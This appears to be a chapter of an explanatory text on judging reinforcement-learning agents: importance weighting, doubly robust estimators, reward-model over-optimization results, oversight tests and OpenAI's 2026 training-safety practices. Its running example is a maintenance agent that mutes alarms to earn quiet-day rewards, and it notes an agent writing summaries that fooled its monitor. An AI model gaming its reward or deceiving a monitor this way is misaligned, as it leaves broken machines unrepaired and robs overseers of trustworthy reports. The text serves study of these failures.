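Suppose the old maintenance policy muted the alarm in 10 of 100 cases and repaired the fault in 90, and a new policy would do each half the time. Muting is five times as common under the new policy, so each record of muting counts 5 times. Each record of a repair counts 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times. With the measured rewards of 2.9 for muting and 2 for repairing, the weighted average is 2.45, exactly what the new policy would earn. For records with several steps, the weights of the steps multiply:

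$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t|s_t)}$$

Here $G_i$ is the return in record $i$. The estimate is right on average if we know the old policy's probabilities and that policy had some chance of taking each action the new policy might take. For example, if nobody ever muted an alarm, the records contain no information about muting.

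Reweighting also can't correct a wrong reward. The old policy earned 2.09 on average, so this evaluation favours more muting. But if the owner inspects the machines and scores each muted one −3 and each repaired one +2, the same weights give −0.5 for the new policy and 1.5 for the old one. The inspections make the calculation a test of intended value, and they are probably also the most expensive part.

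A confidence bound shows how far luck could have distorted the estimate. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and no weight exceeds $c$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true value is no lower than

$$\hat V - c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 1,000 records and weights of at most 5, the lower bound at 95% confidence is 0.19 below the estimate. A cautious owner would adopt the new policy only if this bound exceeds what the old policy earns.

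### Why long tasks need so many records

Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions by tossing a coin, and the new policy picks one of them 66% of the time. The weight for a single step then averages 1, and its square averages about 1.1. If this holds at every step, the average squared weight of a whole record grows exponentially with its length.

| Steps in the task | Average squared weight |
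|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 117 |
| 100 | about 14,000 |

The average squared weight is roughly the number of old records needed to provide as much information as one record of the new policy. For a 100-step task, the owner would need about 1.4 million old records to match 100 new ones, even though the two policies differ only modestly at each step.

The weights also become very uneven. In this example, a typical 100-step record has a weight of about 0.005, while a few rare ones have enormous weights. A sample of several thousand records will usually miss the rare ones, making the estimate far too low, but occasionally the estimate will be far too high.

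If returns can't be negative, the owner can cap every weight at, say, 10. This keeps the lower confidence bound valid, because a cap can only reduce the average. But on a long task the bound may fall to zero or below, which is correct but useless because the owner already knows that returns can't be negative.

### Estimators that need fewer records

A *doubly robust* estimator starts from a model of the value function, $\hat Q$, and uses the records only to correct its errors. For one record, it calculates

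$$\hat V(s_0) + \sum_t \gamma^t\, w_{0:t}\left[\,r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\,\right]$$

and then averages over all records. $\hat V(s)$ is the average of $\hat Q$ over the new policy's actions, and $w_{0:t}$ is the product of the weights up to step $t$. The estimate is right on average if either the weights or the value model is correct, which explains the name.

This makes even a mediocre critic useful. The weights still multiply together, but they now scale the critic's errors, which should be smaller than the whole return. If these errors are a tenth as large, the variance falls by a factor of about 100. In the coin-toss example, that offsets the variance added by about 48 extra steps, so the method still fails on a long enough task.

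State-based estimators avoid the product by comparing how often the two policies visit each state. After 100 days, a machine might be in one of five conditions, and which of the many possible histories led there doesn't affect its future. If the new policy leaves machines badly worn twice as often as the old one, the estimator counts records of badly worn machines double. These weights can stay moderate however long the task is.

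The method requires stronger assumptions. The state has to include everything that affects the future. If it only records whether the alarm is sounding, a muted machine and a repaired one look the same. The old policy must also have visited every state the new one would reach, and estimating the ratios adds error. A language model that takes the whole text so far as its state gains nothing from the method. Different histories never lead to the same text, so the ratio for a state is just the product of the weights again.

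### The over-optimization curve

An estimate that does well on old records may still fail once an agent trains on it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how this happens with reward models, which here predict which of two answers people prefer. Human ratings were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters took the place of people. The study used its labels on pairs of answers to train smaller "proxy" models, then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy. This allowed a comparison between the proxy's score and the large model's score, which was treated as the true score.

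The proxy score kept rising, while the true score rose, peaked and fell. To measure the amount of optimization, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which indicates how far the optimized model's answers have moved from those it gave originally. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, they fitted one formula to *best-of-n* sampling, which writes $n$ answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, and another to reinforcement learning:

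$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true score is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers, rises to 1.00 for the best of 150 and falls to 0.75 for the best of 22,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it held when they checked it on up to 60,000.

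Random errors alone wouldn't produce such a fall. If a proxy equals the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing the highest proxy score still raises the true score on average, though by less than the proxy suggests, as in the optimizer's curse. Gao and colleagues conclude that the fall must have another cause, such as errors that get worse in unusual answers. Shrinking every estimate towards the average, as Smith and Winkler recommend, would therefore not be enough.

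Larger proxies did better, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons no proxy was much better than chance. Penalizing movement away from the original model had the same effect on the true score as stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. A larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than a smaller one, and its true score peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. This is mildly reassuring, but the comparison covered only two model sizes, and the models wrote single answers.

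### Later results on the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimization also occurs when training on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fits these methods too, with GPT-4's verdicts used in place of the true score. Correcting for answer length did not fix over-optimization and may have made it worse. A plain quadratic curve in $d$ fitted about as well, so the evidence for the overall shape is stronger than for the exact formula.

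The 2022 experiments had left open how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose a rule. They prove, in a simplified model, that $M$ comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$ can raise the average true score by no more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the true scores and $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given question. The part with $M$ has a simple explanation. A set of $M$ comparisons covers at most $2M$ answers and gives no information about any others, so the agent can do no better than find the best relevant answer among those. With normally distributed scores, the best of many answers rises only very slowly as their number grows.

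In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and up to 300,000 comparisons, the square-root-of-a-logarithm rule explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Raising $M$ from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles its logarithm, so the possible gain rises by only about 40%. The amount people can safely optimize against an estimate therefore grows with more data, but far more slowly than the data does.

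All these experiments optimize single answers. For long tasks, an overseer would have to measure the curve herself. She would train agents against her estimate for increasing lengths of time, have a more careful panel rescore a sample of what they do, and stop training where the panel's scores peak. This requires a panel that judges better than the estimate being tested, and an environment where a successful hack does no harm. If the panel misses the hack too, its scores and the estimate's will both keep rising.

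Retraining the evaluator on the agent's latest tricks may not be enough either. Wang and colleagues describe how evaluators and agents that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots.

### Whether later events can change the estimate

An overseer can check, before any outcome is known, whether the estimated value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards. She keeps the action fixed, changes the agent's later behavior and recalculates the estimate. If the estimate changes, the agent may be able to raise the action's reward through what it does later. Often she only has to read the program that calculates the reward, so this is probably the easiest test.

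The test is too narrow if it varies only the agent's own later actions. In the loan experiment with a frozen model, another system made the final decision, but hacking still returned because the approval included the result. The test should therefore vary everything that follows the action.

The length of a step also matters. Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending with a reward or with a response that the agent could react to, and they warn that very long or consequential steps are hard to evaluate. If a week of unsupervised work counts as one step, the agent can carry out its whole plan to mute the alarm and file reports within that step, and the estimate passes the test without giving any protection.

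The forecast of quiet days passes even with short steps, because nothing can change it once the agent has acted. But it still includes the distant rewards that favour muting.

### Whether the overseer can say why an action helps

Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area lit by a spotlight. Research on better oversight aims to widen the spotlight, while MONA aims to keep the agent inside it. Before approving an action, the overseer can test whether it is inside by writing down how it will help and what she expects to see besides a high score.

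For a repair, she might write that the worn part will be replaced and the vibration will stop. For muting the alarms, she could write only that there will be fewer alarms, which doesn't distinguish a working machine from a broken one. Wang and colleagues describe this weakness more generally, saying that an evaluator reduces many features to one score, so very different behaviours can get the same score. A useful reason has to mention something that differs between those behaviours.

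People can measure how well an overseer catches hacks by mixing known ones into the actions she reviews. If she approves none of 100, they can be 95% confident that she would approve fewer than 3% of such hacks. This result is weak evidence about hacks nobody has thought of. Requiring written reasons also takes time and excludes good moves she can't explain, such as AlphaGo's Move 37.

### The candidates compared

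| Estimate | Accuracy | Accuracy under optimization | Can later events change it? | Does the overseer know the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer's approval | Depends on her knowledge | Open to persuasion within one step | No | Yes, if she has to state it |
| Simulated outcome | Depends on the simulator | Agent can exploit the simulator's errors | Yes, inside the simulation | Not necessarily |
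| Learned critic | Easy to measure, but often poor at ranking early actions | Large errors in unusual situations | Yes, while it keeps learning | Rarely |
| Forecast | Good records on short questions, few on long ones | Hardly tested | No, but it may include distant rewards | Only if the forecasters explain |
| Early measurement | Good for changes like those tried before | Poor if someone targets the measurement | Yes, until people measure | Not necessarily |
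| Certificate | Proved for the model and the stated property | Strong within the model | No | She can at least read the property |
| Agent's own planning | Depends on its model | Favours overestimated plans | Yes | Often not |

Certificates do best in this table, but they exist only for small systems and for narrow properties of computer chips. Of the rest, only approval is both independent of later events and understandable without extra work by someone else. Its weak point is accuracy, which people have rarely measured on long tasks.

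Consistency checks can rule out some forecasts early, but a forecast that passes them may still be badly wrong. Forecasts and critics are most useful when an overseer knows what to ask but can't estimate the answer herself.

### The tests applied to the muted alarm

The next table applies the tests to the maintenance agent, using several estimates from earlier examples. The first test, whether the estimate predicts quiet days correctly, is the one people could run automatically on past rewards.

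| Estimate | Predicts quiet days correctly | Later events can't change it | Overseer can say how the action helps the machine | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval (+2 for repairing, −3 for muting) | No | Yes | Yes | Repair |
| Simulated days, scored by quiet reports | Yes | No | No | Mute |
| Critic still learning from quiet reports | Yes | No | No | Mute |
| Forecast of quiet days | Yes | Yes | No | Mute |
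| Forecast of the machine's condition | Not its purpose | Yes | Yes | Repair |
| Quiet first week | Yes | No | No | Mute |
| Proof that no alarm sounds from day 2 | Yes | Yes | No | Mute |
| Proof that the fault is gone by day 3 | Not its purpose | Yes | Yes | Repair |

All five estimates that lead to muting predict the quiet days correctly, so an owner who chose an estimate by its accuracy on recorded rewards would pick one of them and reject the overseer's. The independence test rules out three of the five. Only the demand for a reason rules out the other two, the forecast and the proof about alarms.

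The overseer's approval would fail if a misleading report persuaded her, and she might even write down a plausible reason for muting. Seeded examples with misleading descriptions would show how often this happens. The example is invented, so the table illustrates the tests but is not evidence of how often each estimate fails in practice.

### How much outcome data to use

Data on outcomes is the natural way to correct an overseer's mistakes, but if outcomes enter her ratings, the agent can again earn approval by influencing those outcomes. Suppose the agent adds today's reward to a weighted average of the overseer's rating and the number of quiet days that follow. Repairing scores 2 at any weight, because her rating equals the number of quiet days. Muting gives a reward of −0.1 today and brings three quiet days. If she rates muting +2, a weight of 10% on outcomes gives it −0.1 + 0.9 × 2 +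 0.1 × 3 = 2, the same as repairing. The table shows how much weight the outcomes can have before the agent mutes the alarm.

| Overseer's own rating of muting | Weight on outcomes above which the agent mutes |
|---|---|
| −3 (she sees the harm) | 85% |
| 0 (she has no idea) | 70% |
| +2 (she thinks it is as good as a repair) | 10% |

Overseers can add a lot of outcome data without changing the choice if they understand the task, but hardly any if they have been fooled, which is when they most need correcting.

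If the outcome were instead an inspection of the machine, each increase in weight would lower the score for muting, much as simulated hindsight helped in the shop experiment. But the agent would also gain an incentive to influence the inspection.

Using outcomes to judge the overseer is safer than using them to judge the agent's actions. People can inspect a random sample of machines weeks later, compare the results with the overseer's ratings, and decide whether to keep using her ratings in the next training run. The agent's reward for an action then doesn't depend on what happens next. Outcomes can still influence later ratings, because an overseer who keeps seeing good reports from muted machines may start to rate muting higher.

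### What OpenAI requires before long training runs

For a long time, developers mostly tested models before release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for the most dangerous models, those that reach a "Critical" level of capability, whether or not OpenAI planned to release them.

The break-in at Hugging Face led to stricter practice at OpenAI. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks in the summer. It also held back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. The expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computation it covers. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they can't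 establish within 30 minutes that a likely violation of a critical security boundary is a false alarm.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to provide structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a *safety case*, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI extends the idea from deployment to training. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

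Several of the guidelines resemble the tests above. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that AI agents and people should review the training data, and that developers should tune graders to penalize models that exploit their test environments. These penalties address accuracy under optimization, but only for exploits that someone has noticed. Under the guidelines, developers should also track whether models recognize that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run.

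Another guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning. If they did, training could reward reasoning that merely looks good, much as the agent in the loan experiment learned to write summaries that satisfied its monitor. A monitor is more likely to stay informative if its verdicts are never used as rewards.

*OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, says the guidelines also call for several senior people to review the safety case, including a research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and that each should have a veto over the run. The leaders in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

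The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, considers the list far better than current practice but doubts that following all of it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempted violation as an incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model strategically gives up. This seems right for multi-step hacks, because the early steps may be the only ones anyone sees before the damage.

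Some of this had become practice by 18 November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases, requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage, and considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It also measures how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

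Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) describes a further proposal of 30 November, under which all leading developers would have to show adequate safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI cites the competitive disadvantage of its own pause in September as a reason for common standards, since a developer that pauses alone to collect evidence can lose ground to its rivals.
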